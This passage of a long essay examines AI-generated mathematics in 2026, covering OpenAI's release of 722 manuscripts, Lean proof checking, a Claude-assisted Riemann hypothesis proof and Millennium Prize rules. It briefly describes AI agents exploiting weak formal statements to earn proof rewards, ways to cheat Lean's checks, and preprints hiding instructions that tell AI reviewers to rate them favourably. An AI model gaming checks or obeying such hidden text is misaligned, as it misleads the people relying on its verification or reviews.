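The sharpest difference is over whether people must understand a proof before a company releases it. AGMAI accepts that a company may release a proof nobody understands, and says significant results should be released as soon as possible. Alfes and colleagues say that people can't delegate critical judgement or responsibility for the correctness of what they publish. The positions are closer for a proof that Lean has accepted, because someone could reasonably vouch for its correctness without following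 every idea in it. They are hard to reconcile for a long proof that neither a person nor a computer has checked.

The texts also differ somewhat on credit. Under AGMAI's advice, a mathematician who studies an agent's proof until she fully understands it can post a paper and give talks about it. Alfes and colleagues would also want readers to know that the agent found the proof and she explained it.

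All three want better citation, but this may not be enough to protect the people whose ideas a model uses. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out how much a mathematician's career depends on citations. But papers tend to cite only work that is a step or two back. If an AI-written paper cites a mathematician's method and the next hundred papers cite only the AI-written one, she gets one citation for an idea that a hundred papers rely on. AGMAI's rule also applies to papers, not publicity, so OpenAI could follow it and still leave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa out of its Navier–Stokes announcement.

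Alfes and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal for protecting unpublished work. They compare the danger of an AI company using its customers' ideas to front-running in finance, where a broker who knows that a client is about to buy a lot of shares buys some first and profits when the price rises. Financial firms have to keep such information away from staff who could trade on it. An AI company would similarly have to keep its customers' ideas out of its own research, with records that an independent auditor could inspect.

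Such an audit might have settled whether Buckmaster's drafts influenced OpenAI's model, but it would have done nothing about the rumour.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI posted the 722 manuscripts a week after AGMAI published its advice. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summarise the numbers:

- The model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9 percent.
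- OpenAI says it fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems it tried.
- 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Most of the math results OpenAI posted came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. But the model made about 11 attempts for each problem on which it made any progress. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of those problems cost more like $1,000 to $11,000, which is still very cheap.

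Some of the results are major. One 199-page paper, with a Lean proof, shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours. Another paper extends Hilbert's tenth problem to fractions, showing that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results in the release.

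That kind of dependence soon caused trouble. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. A spokesperson called this an iterative process and said the company withdraws papers it can't fix.

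Seventeen corrections and withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but people had barely begun to read the papers. OpenAI had warned in its repository notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website). The quick withdrawals show that a company can do part of what journals expect of an author. It can correct mistakes and lose its reputation over them, even if none of its staff could explain the proof.

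### How far did OpenAI follow the advice?

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on AGMAI's recommendations. It followed some of them.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, saying it is important to continue |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
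| Name the model, and publish prompts and reasoning summaries | Called it "an internal frontier model", and published prompts and summaries for ten results |
| Report time and cost | Estimated the computing used, in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalise as far as possible | Included Lean proofs for 42 percent, and promised more |
| Report failures and how it chose the problems | Gave the number attempted, but its announcement doesn't explain the choice |
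| Cite and explain well | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Fund human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI's success rate is hard to interpret because the company didn't explain how it chose the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 percent rate with the 45 percent rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems may have been harder, or the earlier ones more carefully selected, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

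Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about its failure rate or procedure, and that its report would never pass peer review. The complaint about the failure rate seems too strong, since 372 out of 4,000 gives a rough figure, but the complaint about procedure is fair, because a reader who has ten prompts can't reconstruct how the model produced the other 362 results.

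The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, objected to the release itself. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao reposted on his blog, the association pointed out that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central request. It wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," called the release "a demonstration of power," and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

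Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, thought in *The Mathocalypse* that the line about not asking for the work deserved the mockery it got. He imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying it to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had sent him pages of strange new identities uninvited. He still wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to account. The comparison counters the idea that a result needs an invitation, but it applies less well to how OpenAI released the results, because Ramanujan was one person whom Hardy could question.

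### Should companies hold back?

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, objects to proposals to reserve certain problems for people or to ban AI from mathematics altogether. He compares this to cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but prefer to run the experiments themselves because they would learn more. He argues that if the problems mathematicians work on matter to the public, excluding AI harms the public, and if they don't, it is unclear why the public should pay for them.

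He adds that a readable proof gives people new techniques to study, and that solving a big problem usually leads to deeper ones. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but doesn't think this requires leaving problems unsolved.

Collas (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that theorems and proofs were always the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding.

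The cancer comparison is weaker than it looks. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, but most theorems are useful only once someone understands them well enough to apply them. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects some to follow once mathematicians have absorbed the ideas. He notes that this work could also be left to AI. The need for understanding gives companies a good reason to pay for explanation, but little reason to leave the theorems unproved.

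Juhász's argument is strongest against a permanent ban, which AGMAI doesn't propose. Juhász objects to companies using models that other scientists can't use, and a company could meet that objection by releasing the model. But waiting for the release would still delay results, and delay harms other researchers. Between 21 September and 6 October, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but not which ones, so a doctoral student working on a well-known conjecture couldn't tell whether to keep going. To limit such delays, AGMAI lets companies release proofs before formalising them if waiting would take too long.

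Juhász also thinks critics idealise how mathematicians behaved before AI. He says he always thinks twice before discussing his ideas, because some people take them, occasionally without realising it. He doesn't excuse OpenAI's alleged failures of attribution and confidentiality, but wants to keep them separate from complaints about competition. That seems right, because a company that hears a rumour and races to the answer is behaving much as some mathematicians do.

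### What could make companies comply?

None of these norms binds AI companies. AGMAI says it has no decision-making power at any of them, and the Leiden Declaration is a voluntary statement. Journals can enforce their rules by rejecting papers, but OpenAI reached a huge audience without submitting anything to a journal.

Mathematicians can still withhold their cooperation, as the Association for Human Mathematics urges, or offer it on conditions. At a summit later in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry chose conditional cooperation. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with industry that mathematicians guide, and credit for people who take part in large collaborations.

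Cooperation gives mathematicians some influence, since OpenAI changed parts of its release within a week of getting their advice. But it also carries a risk for the advisers, because OpenAI could cite its consultation with AGMAI while declining the group's main request in the same announcement, and many readers will have noticed only the consultation.

Some of OpenAI's remaining commitments are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can compare the citations in its next batch of papers with those in this one, and count the new Lean proofs. OpenAI also says it is working to release the model responsibly, and a release would partly address the complaint about unequal access. It promised to fund workshops and conferences but gave no amount or date, and it didn't say whether an independent non-profit would distribute the money.

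## What does it take to check a result produced by AI?

AGMAI asks companies to formalise their proofs and also to pay people to understand them. It needs to ask for both because a reader of a new theorem wants to know three things, and no single method supplies them all:

- whether each step of the argument is valid
- whether the thing proved is the thing claimed
- why it is true.

Lean, a proof assistant, checks the steps of a proof, and people check the formal statement, but neither check explains why the theorem is true. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed both checks when even the mathematician who released it couldn't fully explain it.

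### How Lean checks a proof

Lean's core program, the kernel, checks a proof as a long chain of elementary steps. It accepts a step only if the step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. A sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts would normally cause the kernel to reject the proof, but none of those manuscripts came with Lean code.

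People and AI systems can still cheat. They can add an axiom that effectively assumes the answer, include code that interferes with the check, or exploit a bug in the kernel, which has had at least one bug that affected its reliability. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, therefore asks of any AI-written Lean code whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it relies on a bug.

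Even compiling a proof can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Relying on the author's hardware makes a check a little less independent.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone wants to state in Lean that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs like 11 and 13 that differ by two. One way to put this is that, however large a number *n* you choose, there is a bigger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. Here is an attempt, with a complete proof:

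```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

Mathematicians have worked on twin primes for well over a century, so a one-line proof should arouse suspicion. The error is in the arrow, which means "if … then". As written, the statement means only that for every *n* there is some *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. The proof uses *p* = 0, which is never greater than *n*, so there is nothing left to prove. Replacing the arrow with ∧, which means "and", would give the intended statement.

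Lean can accept a proof of a theorem whose statement is too weak, so this kind of mistake is easy to miss. A statement that is too strong is usually caught because it can't be proved. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it and the mistake soon becomes obvious. An AI agent rewarded for finding any proof is also quite likely to find the loophole in a weak statement, since that is the easiest route.

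OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean" could easily have thought that a computer had checked it.

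Reading the statement can take a lot of work too. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of expert-checked mathematics. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its theorem means. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully.

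He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. This is less circular than it sounds. The theorem claims that every finite simple group is on its list, so if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. But a superfluous group on the list would make the theorem weaker without making it false, so proving the theorem wouldn't reveal that error.

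A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, but anyone who studies the written proof to learn the method is relying on an argument that the computer didn't check.

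### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from the well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. Each of these zeros contributes a wave to the count of primes up to *x*, and a zero with a larger real part contributes a larger wave. If Riemann was right, the primes are spread as regularly as they can be.

AI systems approached the problem in stages. In August 2026 a Claude model improved a bound on a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic said it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. In October OpenAI ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on fluid equations,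 released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of Alpöge's statement. The statement's timeline starts on 6 October with an argument in OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November, so the work took about six weeks. Alpöge says he brought the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of that setting for the real problem. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced me".

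He gives one example of what Claude added. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument about a relative of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions that vanish to a high order at chosen points, so their derivatives vanish there too. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so Alpöge and Claude imitated each extra order of vanishing with a theta lift, an operation that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √*X* of these lifts to handle a sum over primes up to *X*, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts.

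Only Alpöge and Anthropic can check this division of labour against the transcripts. As an Anthropic employee he has a reason to praise Claude, although as an author he has a reason to do the opposite. Other mathematicians have already split the credit informally. The Lean community's endorsement calls it Alpöge's proof and congratulates him, while two number theory write-ups call it the "Alpöge/Claude" proof, a byline that no major journal would print. (The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided what to do about its $1 million prize, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.)

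*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, breaks the argument into three parts:

1. **A bound on primes.** The chains of theta lifts show that certain weighted sums over primes stay below roughly *x*^(1/2), give or take a tiny amount in the exponent, throughout some arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with real part above 1/2 would force those sums over the bound somewhere in one of the stretches, so there can't be one.
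3. **No zeros to the left.** The nontrivial zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so a zero on the left would need a partner on the right.

The last two parts use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the bound.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

Alpöge released no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages of "slop". He later called that figure a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

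Each year people announce new proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and nearly all of them fail, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out. An expert who gets a long one in the post has to decide whether it deserves months of attention. With a Lean file, people could start by running it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day and endorsed by the organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib, expresses "full confidence" in the proof and reports on four things:

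| What they examined | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| The formal statement | It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Whether the code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Whether it proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match |
| Whether the proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

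Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers read an exported copy with no executable code, so malicious code in Alpöge's files couldn't have interfered with them.

The people checking the proof had an unusual advantage because the formal statement was in Mathlib before there was a proof, and so before anyone could gain by making it easier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put it there. The short statement is that every complex number at which the zeta function is zero, other than the negative even integers and the number 1, has real part 1/2. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean needs every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. A reader has to know this to see that the exception for 1 is harmless.

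Lean users had been preparing for such a claim. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), one user wanted the Comparator tool, which later checked the match here, to be "battle-tested so it is ready when it is actually needed". Few results will have had this much preparation. An agent that proves a new theorem in an obscure field will often have to write the formal statement itself, and sometimes the definitions too.

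The community's certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed the generalised version, which extends it to a larger family of functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a check of both at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend.

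### Finding out why it is true

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, a few days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them, and placed this one last. He expected people to need some time to digest it, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reported that the author was still absorbing the mathematics himself.

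Progress over the next two weeks was quick:

| Version | Form | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | An explanation |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages, written with three AI systems | Proofs of 13 hypotheses that the argument rests on |
| Luke Sernau, Anthropic colleagues and Claude, 25 November | 76,000 lines of Lean, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | An explanation |
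| Olga Holtz, 2 December | A short paper | A key arithmetic bound |

Sernau's compact version, which passed Rubinstein's checks on 26 November, proves the same theorems in less than half a percent of the original length, so most of the first proof was unnecessary. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) states in its abstract that it doesn't derive the remaining bound. Both human-readable accounts therefore stop at roughly the same place, the hard estimate about primes. In early December, a mathematician still had to read the Lean code for that part or trust it.

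Most theorems won't attract as much interest as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He wouldn't say he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they routinely use, because they haven't read the proofs. Lean is also a better authority than most, because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check.

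The stronger reason to care is that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) reports a widespread feeling that proofs have always been a proxy for human understanding. Someone who found a proof of a hard theorem almost always learned why it was true and could teach others. With a Lean file, mathematicians can have a proof without that understanding. Number theorists can now use the Riemann hypothesis freely, but they can't yet use most of what made its proof work.

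### When the test is an experiment

Most results outside mathematics can't be proved from axioms, so Lean can't check them. To find out whether a newly designed protein binds to its target, for example, somebody has to make the protein and test it.

OpenAI tested protein designs from GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model that worked by reasoning and writing code. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. The rest failed, although each had presumably looked promising enough to test. A similar failure rate would be unacceptable among published proofs, but the designs may still be quite useful because a laboratory can test many and keep the few that work.

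The tests leave open whether the proteins would be useful, since a protein can bind to its target without doing anything useful. A drug would also have to avoid binding to the thousands of other proteins in the body, last long enough to act and not provoke a dangerous immune reaction. Each of those needs its own experiments. The 11 percent also doesn't measure GPT-6.2 alone, because specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. To find out what GPT-6.2 added, researchers would want to run the same specialised models on the same targets without it.

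Experiments can also give wrong results. Suppose 10 of 100 designs bind, and a test detects nine of them but also gives a false positive for 5 percent of the other 90. On average, 4.5 of its 13.5 hits will be false, or one in three. These rates are invented, but in general, the rarer real successes are, the larger the share of hits that are false. Researchers therefore retest the hits with a different method. Running Lean again on the same proof, by contrast, should give the same answer.

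### AI systems as referees

Most papers won't have a Lean proof or a quick experiment that can check their results, so journals depend on referees. AI systems can read a paper in minutes, but their usefulness as referees depends on how many of its errors they find.

AI models tested in 2025 missed most of the serious errors in a set of published papers. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21 percent of the errors. Only about 6 percent of the problems it reported were among the 91, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

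Later that year, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker based on the newer GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. The two studies used different papers and definitions of an error, so the jump from 6 to 83 percent greatly overstates the improvement. The 83 percent also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, which an editor deciding whether to trust a paper most needs to know.

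Both figures are old for AI, and a case from November 2026 suggests that today's systems are much better. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft, according to Torres. Within about eight hours, Vakil had heard from readers whose AI models had found problems. A human referee could not have read 940 pages of number theory in that time. This is one anecdote rather than a detection rate, and Masullo says the draft is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz.

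An AI system's report of an error in a proof is also easier to trust than its report that there are none. A mathematician can check a reported error on page 412 by turning to that page, but confirming that all 940 pages are correct requires checking the whole proof.

Many referees already use AI without telling anyone. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. It estimated that AI had written 21 percent of them entirely and contributed to more than half, though such software can misjudge individual reviews. An AI-written review isn't necessarily bad, and might be better than a cursory one by a person. But the conference's organisers thought a person with relevant expertise had judged the paper, and for perhaps one review in five that may not have happened.

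Authors can also manipulate an AI referee in ways that wouldn't work on a person. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints that used white text or tiny type to hide instructions for AI systems to review them favourably.

### Can machines do all the checking?

The case for automating checking is strongest in mathematics. Until recently, formalising a theorem took so much work that few people did it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers slowly formalised parts of the prime number theorem in a few spare hours at weekends, working from a map of which statements depended on which. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers, and gives instructions. If this becomes normal, referees could spend their time judging whether a result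 is interesting instead of looking for mistakes.

Machines can also help check formal statements. One simple test is to replace the conclusion with something impossible and see whether the proof still works. In the twin prime example, "*p* and *p* + 2 are both prime" could become "1 = 2". Lean would accept nearly the same proof, again with *p* = 0, which would show that the original statement has no content. An AI agent could run hundreds of such tests overnight.

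Passing the checks wouldn't show that the statement is the right one, because the code doesn't record what the author intended. An AI reader can compare the statement with the paper, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote both. Suppose a human reader and an AI reader each miss 30 percent of a writer's errors. If they miss errors independently, 9 percent get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30 percent still get through. Two copies of one model probably miss more of the same errors than two people with different training do.

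In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but are deeply worried by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think this would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. If an AI-written library gets a definition slightly wrong, the next thousand theorems may depend on it. All of them will still pass the proof assistant's kernel check, so someone who knows what the definition was supposed to mean will have to find the mistake.

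## Can a result found with AI win a scientific prize?

AI systems have helped to solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, so the Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide whether anyone has earned the $1 million prize for either. It hasn't paid or refused anyone yet. Its rules don't mention AI or limit how someone finds a proof, but they are much stricter about what has to happen afterwards.

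### Four conditions

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains the version that its board approved in September 2018. Nobody can submit a solution. The institute watches for solutions itself, reasoning that a plausible one would be "effectively unmissable". Before it can award a prize, a solution has to meet four conditions. In early December 2026 they stood like this:

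| Condition | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal, has published it (clause 4a) | Not met. OpenAI posted the paper itself | Not met. Alpöge released Lean code but no paper |
| At least two years have passed since publication (4b) | Not met | Not met |
| Mathematicians around the world generally accept it (4c) | The institute hasn't ruled | The institute hasn't ruled |
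| It answers the official problem (4d) | Apparently, though some experts dislike the outside force | Apparently, since the formal statement matches the one experts vetted |

Publication may be awkward for OpenAI. A qualifying outlet normally needs named editors, a published refereeing process and a place in MathSciNet, the main database of mathematical publications. Journals like that don't accept an AI system as an author. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as "authored by OpenAI", so a person would probably have to be named as an author and take responsibility for the paper before a journal would accept it. The prize rules don't ban AI authors, but in practice the journals' ban applies to the prize too.

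Alpöge could sign a paper himself, but he would have to write one first. No journal is going to referee 60,000 pages.

The institute can, however, relax its requirements for an outlet if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Experts could easily give that advice about a proof that Lean and several other checkers have accepted, so the institute could conceivably accept a public code repository as the outlet. Even then, if it counted from the day of Alpöge's release, it couldn't pay anyone before 20 November 2028.

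To judge general acceptance, the institute may look at how many independent researchers discuss the solution in articles and books, how often it comes up at conferences, and whether it wins other awards. The Riemann proof drew two written explanations and a packed lecture within two weeks, but much of this activity is people trying to find out why the proof works. Two weeks after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians weren't learning much from it.

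The last condition looked more doubtful in September than it does now. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* warned that some experts might call the result a loophole because it relies on the outside force. The rules favour OpenAI because they define a solution by the official description, and for Navier–Stokes they accept an answer in either direction. The complaint also matters less since Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof, which needs no force.

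Meeting all four conditions still doesn't guarantee a prize. The institute can decide that a solution doesn't merit detailed consideration. Otherwise, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and then makes its own decision. It has sole authority to interpret the rules and doesn't have to explain its decision to the people whose work it has evaluated. It normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years, so if it turns down a proof partly because an AI system found it, the public might not learn that until the late 2070s.

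### OpenAI says it won't claim the prize

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company's announcement: "We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result." The article takes this as a sign that OpenAI doubts whether its proof meets the prize's criteria, since a company that had clearly solved the problem would want the prize.

That inference seems weak. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had proved versions C and D of the official problem, both of which allow a force. The prize money also can't matter much to a company that estimates a similar run would cost about $15 million. According to Axios, OpenAI presented the result as evidence of how quickly its systems are improving, and it can do that without a prize.

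The institute chooses the winners without waiting for them to come forward, so there isn't really anything to claim. OpenAI could decline the money if the institute offered it. Until then, its statement doesn't remove its proof from consideration or prevent the institute from rewarding somebody else for work on the same problem.

### Who could receive the money?

Clause 8d makes "any person" eligible except the institute's board members, scientific advisers and certain others with close ties to it. The clause refers to US tax law, where "person" normally includes companies, so OpenAI might qualify. But clause 8a lets the institute divide a prize among several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests the drafters had human beings in mind. An AI system isn't a person on either reading.

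Alpöge is human, but he would have difficulty showing how much of the proof was his. The transcripts might show this, but the institute says it won't consider supplementary material from a solution's author. He would presumably have to describe in the published paper what he and the AI each did, and the institute would have to decide how far to believe him.

Surprisingly for a scientific prize, the rules also don't require a winner to have been first. This could matter for Navier–Stokes, which now has two solutions. The two-year period runs separately for each, starting when a qualifying outlet publishes it. If a journal accepts Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof before anyone publishes OpenAI's, their proof could become eligible first, even though it came later. The institute could then pay the two human authors, wait for OpenAI's proof to become eligible, or try to divide the money.

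Under clause 8c, it could also award nothing if it couldn't decide whether a solution is correct, who should get credit for it or whether an award is appropriate. If new information turned up later, it would have to wait another two years before reconsidering.

### Earlier insights

A solver may have to share the credit. Under clause 8b, the institute pays "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody published earlier. It can mention the earlier work in the prize citation or include its author in the award.

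Navier–Stokes is an obvious case for this clause. The European Mathematical Society wrote that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Most accounts of the dispute leave out Zheng. On 12 September, theHigherGeometer imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa alone, since the institute can't give it to an AI.

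This would be a pleasing outcome, but it requires a loose reading of the rules, because including somebody in an award implies that a solver is also receiving it. The institute could get around this by treating OpenAI as the solver and dividing the money, whether or not OpenAI took its share. It could also use its power to interpret its own rules, though it might then have to explain why it was paying people for a proof they hadn't written.

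Clause 8b covers only published insights, so it doesn't apply to the other half of the Navier–Stokes dispute, which is whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished drafts, or the rumour about them, helped OpenAI. The institute could consider this only as a question of attribution, and would have no access to OpenAI's records.

Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with an argument from OpenAI's October release. If the institute decided that his proof depended crucially on that argument, it would identify a rival company's model as the author of the earlier work.

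### Perelman and Hamilton

The only Millennium Prize the institute has awarded ended in a dispute about earlier work. In 2002 and 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted three papers on arXiv that proved the Poincaré conjecture, which says roughly that a finite three-dimensional space with no edges or holes is a kind of sphere. He never submitted them to a journal, but several teams spent years writing out the details, and in 2010 the institute offered him the $1 million.

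Perelman turned down the prize. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute hadn't also given it to Richard Hamilton, an American mathematician. Hamilton had introduced Ricci flow in 1982, a process that smooths out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through metal, and had developed a plan for using it to prove the conjecture. The plan stalled because the space can pinch or tear during the flow. Perelman worked out how to control this, but he considered Hamilton's contribution no smaller than his own.

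The institute could have included Hamilton, since its rules at the time already had a provision much like clause 8b, but it evidently thought the prize was for finishing the proof. A year later, another committee partly made up for this by giving Hamilton a share of the Shaw Prize in mathematics, also worth $1 million. The institute used the money Perelman refused to fund a position for young mathematicians in Paris, so it also has a precedent for what to do if OpenAI refuses a prize.

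Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are in roughly Hamilton's position, although they got their own method to work for simpler equations. If the institute followed its 2010 decision, it would thank them in the citation and leave them out of the award. Leaving Hamilton out was hard to justify even though Perelman had done something nobody else had managed in twenty years, and Perelman felt strongly enough about Hamilton's share of the credit to give up the money. The same decision would be harder to justify now, because OpenAI's agents took only four days, and the faster a machine can finish a research programme, the more of the credit should go to whoever started it.

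### What the institute has said

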